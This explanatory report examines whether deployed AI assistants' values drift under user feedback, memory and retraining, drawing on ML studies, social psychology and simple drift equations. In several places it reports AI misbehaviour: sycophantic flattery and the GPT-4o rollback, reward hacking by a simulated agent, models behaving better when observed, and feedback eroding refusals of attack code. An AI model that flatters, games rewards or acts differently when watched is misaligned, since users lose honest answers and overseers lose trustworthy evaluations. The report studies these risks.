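# Do the values of deployed AI systems stay stable when they depend on ongoing social feedback?

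## What it means for an AI's values to depend on feedback

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text a piece at a time. What a model writes depends mainly on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, and its context, the text it is given when it answers, including the conversation so far. A developer can finish training and serve the same model to millions of people for months without changing the weights. The developer can also let people's use of the system change its later behaviour, by having it keep notes about each person or by training it again on answers that people liked. Its behaviour then depends in part on social feedback, which includes ratings, thanks, complaints, pushback and a user's return the next day.

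To tell whether an AI system's values stay stable under ongoing social feedback, we need to know what a value is in such a system and how users' approval can affect it.

### How researchers measure a model's values

A value here means a system's lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or ways of acting. Researchers measure this tendency by what the system says and does. Nobody can yet determine a model's values from its weights.

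The simplest way to measure a model's values is to ask for its opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked several models 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question and had GPT-4o classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each of these three stances. They treat the value itself as hidden and the stance in an answer as observable evidence of it.

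Other studies look at the choices models make. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible actions for each, with each action representing one of ten basic human values, such as security or benevolence. Ten models picked among the actions and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. The models' choices were almost identical to one another, but their questionnaire answers predicted those choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants. Economists have long known about this gap between stated and revealed preferences, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies their terms to language models.

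Part of the gap between the values a model states and the values its choices show comes from how they are measured. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked sixteen values in the abstract with how their choices in dilemmas ranked them. It varied the answer options while keeping each model's weights the same. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a winner in every abstract comparison, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference", and the researchers excluded those comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models.

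A third method is to watch what a model does with tools. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers told models to send money to a recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others, and the number of attempts rose with the model's stated preference for donating to that recipient. So a model's stated preferences can match its behavior, at least on a narrow question.

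Asking a model to describe its own behaviour works less well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's description of itself predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than other models' descriptions of themselves did (0.35). An assistant's assurance that its values have not changed is therefore weak evidence.

All of these methods record outputs, and different internal processes could produce the same output. A model that refuses a dangerous request may be weighing the harm, reacting to a phrase, or responding to signs of a test.

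### How training sets values

A new model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these comparisons to train a reward model that predicts people's ratings, then trains the assistant to score well on it. A penalty discourages the assistant from straying too far from an earlier version, called the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model.

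A written constitution can replace many of the human ratings. The developer writes principles, and a model judges which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI and publishes a constitution for Claude. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Such documents leave gaps, and Mahajan and colleagues note that when principles conflict, the annotators and the training algorithm determine how the conflict is resolved.

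Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' values through fine-tuning and preference optimization and found that most of the change happened during fine-tuning. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became much more neutral on immigration. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, moved towards supporting immigration instead. Preference optimization afterwards usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs that did differ in values, the model's values shifted. User ratings should therefore matter most where the rated answers express different values, as with a refusal and a helpful reply to the same request.

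Training can also exaggerate the majority opinion in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions where two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied each group's share of the answers from 0 to 100%. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. The effect shrank when the models reasoned before answering. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in a commercial assistant is unknown. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model simply averages its raters' opinions.

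After post-training, the developer normally freezes the model's weights, tests the model and releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling such a model it did a good job does not change its weights.

### Three routes from users to the system

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses the example of a coding assistant to show how learning from users could weaken refusals. The assistant declines to write code that exploits a security hole. Users object that they are security professionals testing their own systems, and many of them are telling the truth. The same objections can reach the assistant by three routes.

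**The current conversation.** A user's objection becomes part of the context for the model's next answer, and the model may give way. Any shift lasts only as long as the chat, so the user can undo it by opening a new one. The user can also read the whole exchange, except for any hidden instructions the company has placed before it. The effect of text or other interventions at answering time depends on the model's training. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, an override that did not change the weights flipped 58% of answers in models that had been neutral after both rounds of training, but only 2% in models that had leaned Republican after both.

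**Persistent memory.** The system saves a note, for example that a user works in security testing and dislikes warnings, and adds it to the context of later chats. The assistant may then comply at the first request, even though the chat contains no argument for doing so. The weights don't change, and other users see no difference unless they share the memory. In most products the user can read and delete the note. Deletion can take some care, because the same information may remain in an old chat or a connected app and be picked up again.

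Feedback can change a model's values through weight updates. Suppose thousands of users mark refusals down and reward the answers they get after objecting. If the developer trains on those signals, the model can learn that people who push back are usually legitimate, and refuse less. That change affects all users, including those who never complained and those who lie about their jobs. Nobody can read the change in the weights, so the developer has to test for it. Nobody can delete it separately either, as they could a saved note. The developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, but this also removes whatever else the model learned from the update.

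The alternative is to train the change away, but the result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned politically slanted models a second time on an even mix of opinions, and the models returned to about the middle regardless of their initial slant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same mix left their slant nearly unchanged.

Developers can update a model's weights periodically, with months of data collection, training and testing between versions, or continuously, while people use the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term "continual learning" only for changes to the weights. In a broader sense, the term covers any lasting update during deployment, including changes to stored text, and by that standard an assistant with memory already learns continually.

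Feedback can also pass from one route to another. A user's objection in a chat can be saved as a memory, and the chat and the memory can both become training data.

### What counts as drift

Drift is a change in measured values, away from a stated reference point, that nobody decided on. Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" more broadly, for any shift during training, wanted or not. If the coding assistant refuses less often this year than last, drift is only one possible explanation.

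The company may have decided to be more permissive with security work, or the user may have asked for fewer warnings. Those are intended adaptations, whether or not they are good ones.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user more than the facts or good judgement support. If an assistant gives in to anyone who objects three times, and has done so since its release, it is sycophantic but has not drifted. If a year later it gives in after one objection, and nobody chose that change, it has drifted towards greater sycophancy. An assistant can also drift the other way, towards refusing harmless requests.

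Loss of skill is harder to distinguish from drift. Neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities when they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting), and the weights that hold a model's abilities also hold its refusals. The assistant might help with an attack because it no longer recognises malicious code. Researchers can test this by asking it to label code samples as harmful or harmless. If it still labels them correctly and helps anyway, lost skill is an unlikely explanation.

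Feedback can change a deployed model's behaviour in ways nobody chose. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at the software company Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and it edited less often. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Asking more questions is a modest thing to call a value, but it was a tendency to favour one way of acting, and it shifted from its earlier level.

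The team could see the fall because it had earlier editing rates to compare with. Any claim of drift needs a similar reference point, which for an AI system means a particular version with its answers to a fixed set of requests on record. A falling refusal rate in a company's logs is not enough to show drift, since users may have begun to ask for safer things.

A test of whether an AI's values depend on feedback also needs a control in which everything but the feedback stays the same. For a long conversation, the control could be an equally long one in which the user never objects. For memory, it is the same model given the same input without the stored notes. For weight updates, researchers can train a second copy for just as long on feedback unrelated to refusals.

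The change must also be larger than the noise in the measure. When Huang and colleagues reworded their questionnaire five ways, the scores varied by about 9% of their average, compared with 2.5% for the choices in scenarios. A study that changed its wording between two measurements could mistakenly report drift in a model that had not changed.

### What products do in late 2026

Every assistant uses the first route, and memory is now common. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. These were short notes, written mostly when a user asked for them. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new system, built on that process, that rewrites its stored memories over time. Users can correct a summary of their memories, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may be incomplete and that deleting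 a chat may not delete a memory made from it.

Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Claude now saves topics during a chat, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists a user's role and communication preferences among the things Claude remembers, and the note in the refusal example is of this kind. Claude doesn't save information about health, religion or politics unless the user opts in. Memory is on by default for individual plans, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now also works in Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks. Google's Gemini can also draw on past chats, which users can view and delete.

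Some developers also retrain their models periodically on user data. OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off, but by default it does not train on data from business and education accounts. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that companies using Microsoft's Foundry platform can have experts rate an agent's work, use the ratings to improve it further, and adapt some models by reinforcement learning on company data.

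No general-purpose frontier model appears to update its weights continuously from live use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no lab had released one, and there has been no sign of a launch since. Cursor comes closest. Jackson and colleagues report that it can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, trained on reward signals from users' responses to the previous one. For Tab, its code autocomplete model, Cursor says rolling out a version and collecting the next data takes one and a half to two hours.

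Composer is specialised but capable. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on Cursor's own coding test, just behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at their highest settings. The published results for the five-hour cycle are from an earlier version, Composer 1.5. In that cycle, the model learns in batches and the team tests each new version before users get it, so the process is closer to very fast periodic retraining than to a model changing mid-conversation.

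Companies have practical reasons to be cautious about updating a deployed model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, forgetting, deliberate data poisoning and the difficulty of rolling back among the problems a company must solve before it does so. Its author expects companies to adopt weight updates first in high-volume, valuable work where feedback is clear, a description that fits coding well.

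## What human social learning predicts when approval changes or stops

Adults teach children good manners through praise and scolding, and most children keep those manners when the adults leave the room. If approval alone sustained the behaviour, it should fade once the approval stopped. Some behaviour does fade this way, and psychologists have tried to explain why the rest persists.

### Reinforcement, extinction and imitation

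Reinforcement occurs when a reward makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again, and extinction occurs when that behaviour dies away after the reward stops. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, describes experiments that showed both. The experimenters used electronic amplification to detect muscle movements too small for a person to notice. Whenever the movement occurred, they paid the person or ended something unpleasant. The movements became much more frequent, then declined abruptly once the rewards stopped. None of the participants could say what they had been doing to earn the rewards.

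People usually respond to approval less blindly than this. Bandura argues that a reward mainly shows people which action succeeds and gives them a reason to repeat it. In several studies, experimenters rewarded certain kinds of words in conversation without explaining the rule. People used those words slightly more often before they worked out the rule, and much more often afterwards. Those who understood the rule but didn't care for the reward didn't change, and some did the opposite of what was rewarded.

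Whether a behavior lasts after approval ends can depend on whether the person learned something from the approval or only wanted to please. A cook who learned from compliments that a soup needs salt will still know it when the compliments stop, but one who added salt only to please a guest has no reason to continue after the guest leaves.

Bandura also thought reward was a poor way to create new behaviour, though a powerful way to regulate behaviour people already had. Nobody could teach a child to talk by waiting for random sounds and rewarding the right ones. People learn most of what they do from examples. According to a summary by the research database company EBSCO, children in Bandura's Bobo doll experiment learned aggressive behaviour by watching aggressive adults, regardless of reinforcement. The children did not need approval to learn the behaviour, though approval may still affect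 whether a child shows it.

### From compliance to internalization

Internalization is the process by which a person comes to hold a value without the approval from others that first sustained it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began studying it in the 1950s with an experiment on seventh-grade students. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that the students heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their own views, then wrote essays on the subject. One group was strongly encouraged to support the speaker and assured of a reward for doing so, while the other had much more freedom. The pressured students agreed with the speaker more in their essays, but questionnaires before and after the talk showed that the freer students changed their minds more.

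Kelman later distinguished three ways of accepting influence, because he decided that the split between public agreement and private belief was too crude. Some converts sincerely believe what their group believes, but stop believing it when they lose the group.

| Process | Why the person goes along | When the behaviour appears | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval | When the other person can observe it | A change in what earns the reward |
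| Identification | To keep a relationship that is part of the person's sense of self | When the relationship is on the person's mind | A change in what keeps the relationship satisfying |
| Internalization | Because the behaviour fits the person's own values | When those values bear on the matter | A change in what seems to serve those values best |

Kelman tested the scheme in an experiment published as *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). Black college freshmen listened to one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. Depending on the recording, the speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. Each student then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would see the answers to one of them. The speaker would not see the answers to another, but was still on the student's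 mind. For the last, the speaker would not see the answers and was no longer on the student's mind.

The powerful speaker influenced students' answers only when the speaker would see them. The attractive speaker influenced answers even without surveillance, but only when the speaker was on the student's mind. The credible speaker influenced answers in all three conditions. If Kelman had used only the first questionnaire, the three kinds of influence would have looked alike.

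Kelman notes that even internalized behaviour does not always prevail over competing values or the demands of a situation, and that it tends to be more flexible than behaviour people adopt to please someone. His account also assumes that the person already has values the new behaviour can fit.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who developed self-determination theory, describe a more gradual path. They place people who follow a rule to avoid guilt or to feel proud between those who obey for a reward and those who act from conviction. People in this middle group have partly taken in the rule without fully endorsing it. They no longer need anyone else's approval, because they approve or disapprove of themselves.

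### Approval without an audience

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children come to comply with norms through ordinary learning, much as they learn to reach for toys, except that the reward is often a hug or a smile. Brain studies fit this view. When people judge how attractive a face is and then hear that others agree, the agreement activates the same reward system as food or money.

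According to Heyes, compliance can outlast these rewards in two ways. One is habit. A Victorian child who stood up whenever an adult entered the room would eventually do so as a reflex and find it hard to stop. The action can also become rewarding in itself. The child has so often received attention and smiles while standing up that the feeling of the movement becomes pleasant in that setting, and the child no longer expects anything for it.

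Researchers can test whether something has become rewarding in itself by making the reward it predicts unappealing. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then put the rats off the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue. Since they no longer wanted the drink, they could not have been using the cue to get it.

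However, it is easy to overestimate how committed people are to fairness when they have no audience. In laboratory games, people will pay to punish a stranger who cheats another stranger, even when all the players are anonymous. Heyes points out that people seldom do this in more natural experiments when nobody is watching. An experimenter is always watching a laboratory game, so some of the players' apparent commitment to fairness may be a wish to impress them.

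Approval can also be imaginary. According to the Approval Reward hypothesis, the human brain has an innate reward for being well regarded, which is strongest when a friend or an admired person is paying attention. Imagining that person's reaction produces a weaker version. Someone who picks up litter on an empty street might feel a little proud because they vaguely imagine how it would look to a friend. If the hypothesis is right that people do this thousands of times a day, they rarely go without approval, even when they are alone.

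This would keep behaviour going when nobody is watching, but the behaviour could still change if the person began to care what a different audience thought. A teenager who starts to admire a different group will imagine that group's reactions and feel proud of different things. The teenager's values would change even without any praise from the new group.

The evidence for Approval Reward is mostly introspection and everyday observation, and nobody has yet identified the groups of brain cells that the hypothesis requires. The hypothesis is also so broad that it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. For example, the same reward is supposed to explain why people save up for a car. Still, the hypothesis separates two kinds of stability, since a value can persist when a person is alone but still change as other people's views change.

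### Why feedback moves values and imitation can preserve them

Rigoli and Lennon try to explain how a whole society's values change. They define a value as the number a person's mind attaches to an outcome, positive if the outcome is desirable and negative if not. They separate values from beliefs about how to get an outcome, such as which route to the shops is best. A person who starts to enjoy the walk there has changed a value.

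On this account, people acquire new values in two main ways. An outcome can gain value by repeatedly coming before something that is already rewarding, as the rats' cue did. It can also gain value because other people seem to want it. In one experiment, children aged three to five earned a plastic disc for each correct answer in a task, but the discs made no difference to their performance. After the children watched other children receive discs, they did better when they went back to earning discs themselves.

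When society changes, learning from rewards and learning by copying others can lead people to different values. New circumstances reward new behaviour, and the people who experience those rewards begin to value different things. Others mostly copy the majority, which still has its old values. Rigoli and Lennon suggest this happened in the English textile industry at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A few employers profited from new machines and came to value innovation, while a larger number copied their peers and held to the traditions of the guilds. Copying the majority might also explain why some rituals and taboos persist long after anyone benefits from them.

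The historical examples illustrate the theory but do not test it, and the authors call the textile case speculation. Imitation slows a change in values only while most of the people being copied still hold the old values, and it speeds up the change once most of them have adopted new ones.

Language models learn by imitation in pretraining and again in supervised fine-tuning. Most of the value change that Bhatia and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning, so imitation does not always preserve a model's values. It should do so only if the examples express those values. Mixing older examples into each new round of training, or penalising departures from a reference model, provides some of the stability that a human learner gets from copying the majority.

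### A learner whose caregiver leaves

Unlike studies of children, computer simulations can isolate the effect of approval. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built small artificial learners, gave them a caregiver, and then removed it.

They started from a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts one step at a time. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the chances that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for the result, and it discounts later rewards slightly. They added a caregiver whose only action is to give the learner a positive or negative social reward. A variable P equals 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent.

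The agent learns in a five-by-five grid with a green square and three obstacles in random positions. In each episode it has 20 steps, and at each step it can turn or move forward. Each move forward reduces its reward by 0.045. While the caregiver is present, it gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reaches the green square. The agent gets no other reward for reaching the square.

Suppose the agent must move forward four times to get there. With the caregiver present, it earns 0.4 minus 0.18, or 0.22, for the trip, ignoring the small discount. With the caregiver gone, it loses 0.18 for the same trip and nothing for turning on the spot.

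When the caregiver stayed, the ordinary learner's performance rose to near the best possible level. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the learner's performance quickly fell to zero. This is extinction, and it happened because the learner kept learning, and each new episode gave it evidence that travelling to the green square no longer brought a reward. If moving had carried no penalty, the missing reward would have left the learner indifferent between going and staying, and would not have pushed it to stop going.

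The second learner had an internal model of social reward. This was a separate neural network, which the researchers trained on the caregiver's rewards to predict how much reward a given action would earn in a given state. Once the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the caregiver's rewards. The learner's total utility was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment (here, only the cost of moving), Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal reward. With the caregiver present, P is 1 and the last term vanishes. With the caregiver absent, P is 0 and the internal reward takes over. This learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had never left.

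The same thing happened in a two-player version that tested a simple form of helping. A boulder blocked another player's path, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when that player reached the goal. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary learner stopped moving the boulder, but the learner with the internal model kept helping. Approval alone doesn't show whether the approved act is an end or only a means. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the caregiver had given the reward earlier, for moving the boulder, the agent could have learned that moving boulders was the goal.

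An internal standard can also be wrong. In the main experiments, each doubling of the number of social rewards cut the internal model's prediction error about tenfold. When the researchers trained the model on one twelfth of the data and again removed the caregiver, the agent's internal reward rose but it reached fewer goals. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model scored highly, without ever reaching the green square. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while failing at the goal. With no caregiver present, nothing in the agent's rewards could correct the error.

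Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver is unusually consistent and always rewards the same outcome, so the experiments cover approval that stops but not approval that changes. A learner that perfectly internalized one caregiver's rewards would keep pursuing them even after the community had adopted different ones. That would be a problem if AI systems should be able to follow norms as they change, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks.

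### What a frozen policy keeps and what it gives up

A simpler way to prevent unlearning is to stop the agent from learning by freezing its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A frozen policy stays the same whatever rewards follow, so the caregiver's departure cannot weaken it.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested how losing the caregiver's feedback affects agents. They trained agents with the caregiver for 6,000 episodes on grids with one obstacle, then moved them to grids with five. One version received no further training. Another trained on the harder grids for a further 6,000 episodes, with rewards only from its internal model. A third trained for the same number of episodes with the caregiver's true rewards. The researchers then scored all three on 100 new episodes by the reward the caregiver would have given.

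The frozen agent had some success. The agent with the internal model did significantly better, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the agent with the true rewards. It also beat the frozen agent on all but one of a handful of hand-designed layouts. The exception was a grid of four rooms, where all the agents did about as well as possible.

Each version was run only ten times, so the lack of a significant difference between the internal model and the true rewards does not establish that the model was just as good. The frozen agent also had no practice on the harder grids, while the agents it was compared with had 6,000 episodes. Its lower score may therefore reflect less skill at getting around obstacles, and does not show that freezing weakened its tendency to head for the green square.

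Even so, the experiment shows that an agent that keeps learning can lose a value when approval stops, unless some internal standard replaces the approval. If the agent stops learning, it keeps the value but has to apply it to new situations with the skill it already has.

Most deployed language models are closer to the frozen agent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, since both learn to predict other people's approval. But developers normally use the reward model only during training. After release, an assistant with fixed weights has no internal reward and does not learn. Cursor's Composer is more like a learner whose caregiver is still present, because its developers retrain it on users' reactions every few hours.

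### What this predicts for AI systems

If an AI system's good behaviour resembles compliance, it should depend on who appears to be present. Researchers could test this with a version of Kelman's three questionnaires, asking the same model the same question under three conditions: the user has stated a view and will rate the answer, the user has stated a view but will not rate the answer, and the model has no information about the user. An answer that changes only when the user will rate it would look like compliance, while one that changes whenever the user has stated a view would look more like identification.

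A model with fixed weights could show both patterns on the day of its release. Neither would be drift, because the way the model responds to audiences would not have changed. The results would still matter for measuring drift, since a model may behave better in tests where it is obviously being observed than it does elsewhere, as people do in laboratory games.

Persistent memory should make a particular user's influence on an AI system last longer. Kelman found that identification affects people when they have the relationship in mind, and a stored note about a user puts that user back into the context of every chat. If the note causes a change in the system's values, that change should disappear in the no-memory control.

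When developers train a model on user ratings, its weights can come to reflect the preferences of its current users. A coding assistant whose users are mostly cautious bank employees might learn to refuse risky requests. If hobbyists who dislike refusals gradually replace them, the assistant would probably come to refuse less, even though nobody at the company chose that change. Its values would have changed with its users, much as the teenager's changed with new friends.

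The prediction about feedback ending depends on whether training continues. If the company stops collecting ratings and leaves the weights alone, the assistant should go on refusing as before. If the company stops rewarding refusals but continues to train the assistant to complete tasks, refusals should decline. Each refusal then earns nothing and forfeits the reward for a completed task, just as the agent lost 0.18 on each trip to the green square. The decline should be faster where refusals prevent more completed tasks.

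The company could replace the missing ratings with a reward model trained on old ones. By analogy with the internal model in the grid, the reward model should preserve the refusals where the old ratings were plentiful. Where they were sparse, the assistant could learn behaviour that scores well but that the original users would have disliked.

### Human mechanisms that language models lack

Language models differ from people in ways that affect these predictions. When a model's weights are fixed, approval within a conversation can only do what Bandura called informing, which means the model can infer from it what the user wants. So if an assistant grows less agreeable after a user stops praising it, the model is responding to a changed context rather than undergoing extinction, and the old behaviour may return as soon as the praise does.

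An assistant with fixed weights also can't form habits. The Victorian child stood up for visitors more automatically with repetition, but an assistant that has refused a million requests is no more inclined to refuse the next one, unless those refusals are added to its memory or training data. Lack of practice doesn't weaken that inclination either.

It is harder to say whether models have anything like imagined approval. They learned from text by people who feel pride and shame, and they can reproduce the behaviour that goes with those feelings. Some researchers find this hopeful, while others expect the resemblance to break down in more capable systems. One reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning for AI typically rewards outward behaviour. If a rater rewards a system for following a rule, the system could learn to follow it or only to be seen following it. Both would earn the same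 reward while the rater was watching. A person who feels ashamed in private has another reason to follow the rule, and such a system may lack that reason.

Language models also acquire norms in a different order from children. On Heyes's account, young children first learn to comply through reward and example, and only later learn to discuss what is allowed and forbidden. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of such discussion before anyone rewards its behavior. It may therefore be able to explain a norm fluently without being equally inclined to act on it. This is another reason to measure a model's choices as well as its stated values.

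People are selective about whose approval they value. Rigoli and Lennon report that learners are more likely to copy people who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and that children favour people who intend to teach them. When a language model is trained, the developer, not the model, decides whose ratings count and how much, so a large group of careless users can have more influence than a small group of careful ones.

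Finally, a caregiver usually wants the child to do well. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval is a low-risk way to learn, because a scolding about a poisonous mushroom does far less harm than eating one. It adds that a learner can rely on approval only if the person giving it shares at least some of the learner's interests, as a farmer does when teaching a son or daughter to plant. Users of an AI assistant often share its developer's interest in a correct answer. But some want flattery, and some want help with an attack. A system that internalized the approval of users like these would keep the resulting values after they had left.

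## Mathematical models of drift under repeated feedback

An assistant that gives way to its users slightly more after each round of feedback could end up a little more agreeable than it was at release, or agreeing with almost everything. Simple mathematical models show which conditions lead to each outcome.

### When drift levels off and when it runs away

Let d(t) be the distance between an assistant's measured values and the reference point after t rounds of feedback. A round could be a turn of conversation, an update to stored memories or a retraining. One simple rule for the next round is

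d(t+1) = (1 − k + g)·d(t) + p

Here p is steady social pressure, the drift that users' approval adds each round. The pull back to the reference, k, is the fraction of existing drift that each round removes. Self-reinforcement, g, is the extra drift that existing drift causes each round, as a fraction of existing drift. It could arise if a flattering assistant attracts users who like flattery, or if an agent learns from its own record of rewarded rule-breaking, as in the alignment tipping process.

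The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. If k is larger than g, drift settles at p/(k − g), where the pull removes as much drift as the other two forces add. In the table, drift starts at zero and p is 0.05.

| Pull (k) | Self-reinforcement (g) | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Settles at 0.25 |
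| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Settles at 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 10.5 | Grows without limit |

Users push equally hard in all three cases. After five rounds, the drift that will settle at 1.0 and the drift that will never settle differ by only 0.05, so a short test could easily fail to tell them apart. Real measures also have a maximum, such as agreeing with users 100% of the time, so runaway drift would end at that extreme.

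If the pressure stops, drift shrinks by a fifth each round when k is 0.2 and g is 0. With k unchanged and g at 0.15, it shrinks by only a twentieth each round and takes about 14 rounds to halve. When g is greater than k, any existing drift keeps growing without further pressure, so reducing the pressure early would only delay the result.

### Equilibria in long conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that a model's drift from its instructions levels off as a conversation continues. At each turn, they gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to possible next words. They used GPT-4.1, with the original goal in its context, to represent a model that keeps to the goal. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities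 match and rises as they separate.

Their recurrence for this divergence, D, has the same general form as the rule above:

D(t+1) = D(t) + h(D(t)) + η − δ

The function h is the systematic change caused by imperfect memory of the conversation, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. An equilibrium is a level of D at which the expected change is zero.

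To show that D approaches such a level, Dongre and colleagues assume that the noise is bounded and that the gap to the equilibrium shrinks by some proportion each turn. The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which amounts to assuming that k is larger than g, so the mathematics can't establish that conversations settle down. They also derive an upper limit on how far D can be from its equilibrium, but when corrections outweigh noise this limit eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance. They present the result as an aid to interpretation, and the evidence for equilibria has to come from their experiments.

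In one experiment, models had to rewrite a passage over eight turns, using exactly three bullet points and a formal academic tone while staying within a word limit. Each turn added a conflicting request, such as to sound more conversational or to include a personal anecdote. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising. From the turn-to-turn changes, the researchers estimated an equilibrium divergence of 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell to 17.6 when they repeated the original instructions at two points. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

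The researchers also found that divergence tended to fall after a turn where it was high, and took this as a sign of a restoring force. But the same pattern would appear if each turn's divergence varied randomly around an average, unaffected by the turn before. A graph of the change in divergence against its current level would then have a slope of −1, and the slopes for Llama 3.1 70B were −1.05 without reminders and −1.01 with them. The slope for the 8B model with reminders was −2.44, which in a linear model would mean ever-wider swings around the equilibrium. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate these slopes well.

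The other experiment used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent serves simulated shop and airline customers. Here the models under test played the customers, each with a fixed goal and personality. Divergence again stayed within a narrow range. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered average divergence by 6 to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the customers kept to their goals rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

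This is reasonable evidence that straying from a task need not keep getting worse over a short conversation. It is weaker evidence about values, because Dongre and colleagues distinguish the loss of context they study from a departure from intended values, and nobody in the experiments rewarded the models with approval. Their measure could also miss sycophancy, because the divergence between the test model and GPT-4.1 would stay the same if both gave in to a user equally.

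### Training against a fixed or a moving reference

For changes to the weights, the pull back to the reference has an exact form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the penalty for straying from the reference model is a number β times the KL divergence from it. The ideal solution, which maximises reward minus this penalty, gives each possible reply a new probability:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward/β)

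The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. A small β gives the reward more influence, while a large β keeps the model closer to the reference. Practical training methods only approximate this solution.

Suppose the reference model gives a flattering reply to a prompt 5% of the time and an honest one 95% of the time. If the flattering reply earns 1 more point of reward and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Odds of 5 to 95 become about 37 to 95, so the new model flatters about 28% of the time.

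If the developer runs more rounds with the same reward and keeps the original model as the reference, flattery stays at 28%. If each round instead uses the latest model as the reference, the odds of flattery grow by another factor of 7.4 each time, so flattery reaches about 74% after the second round and about 96% after the third.

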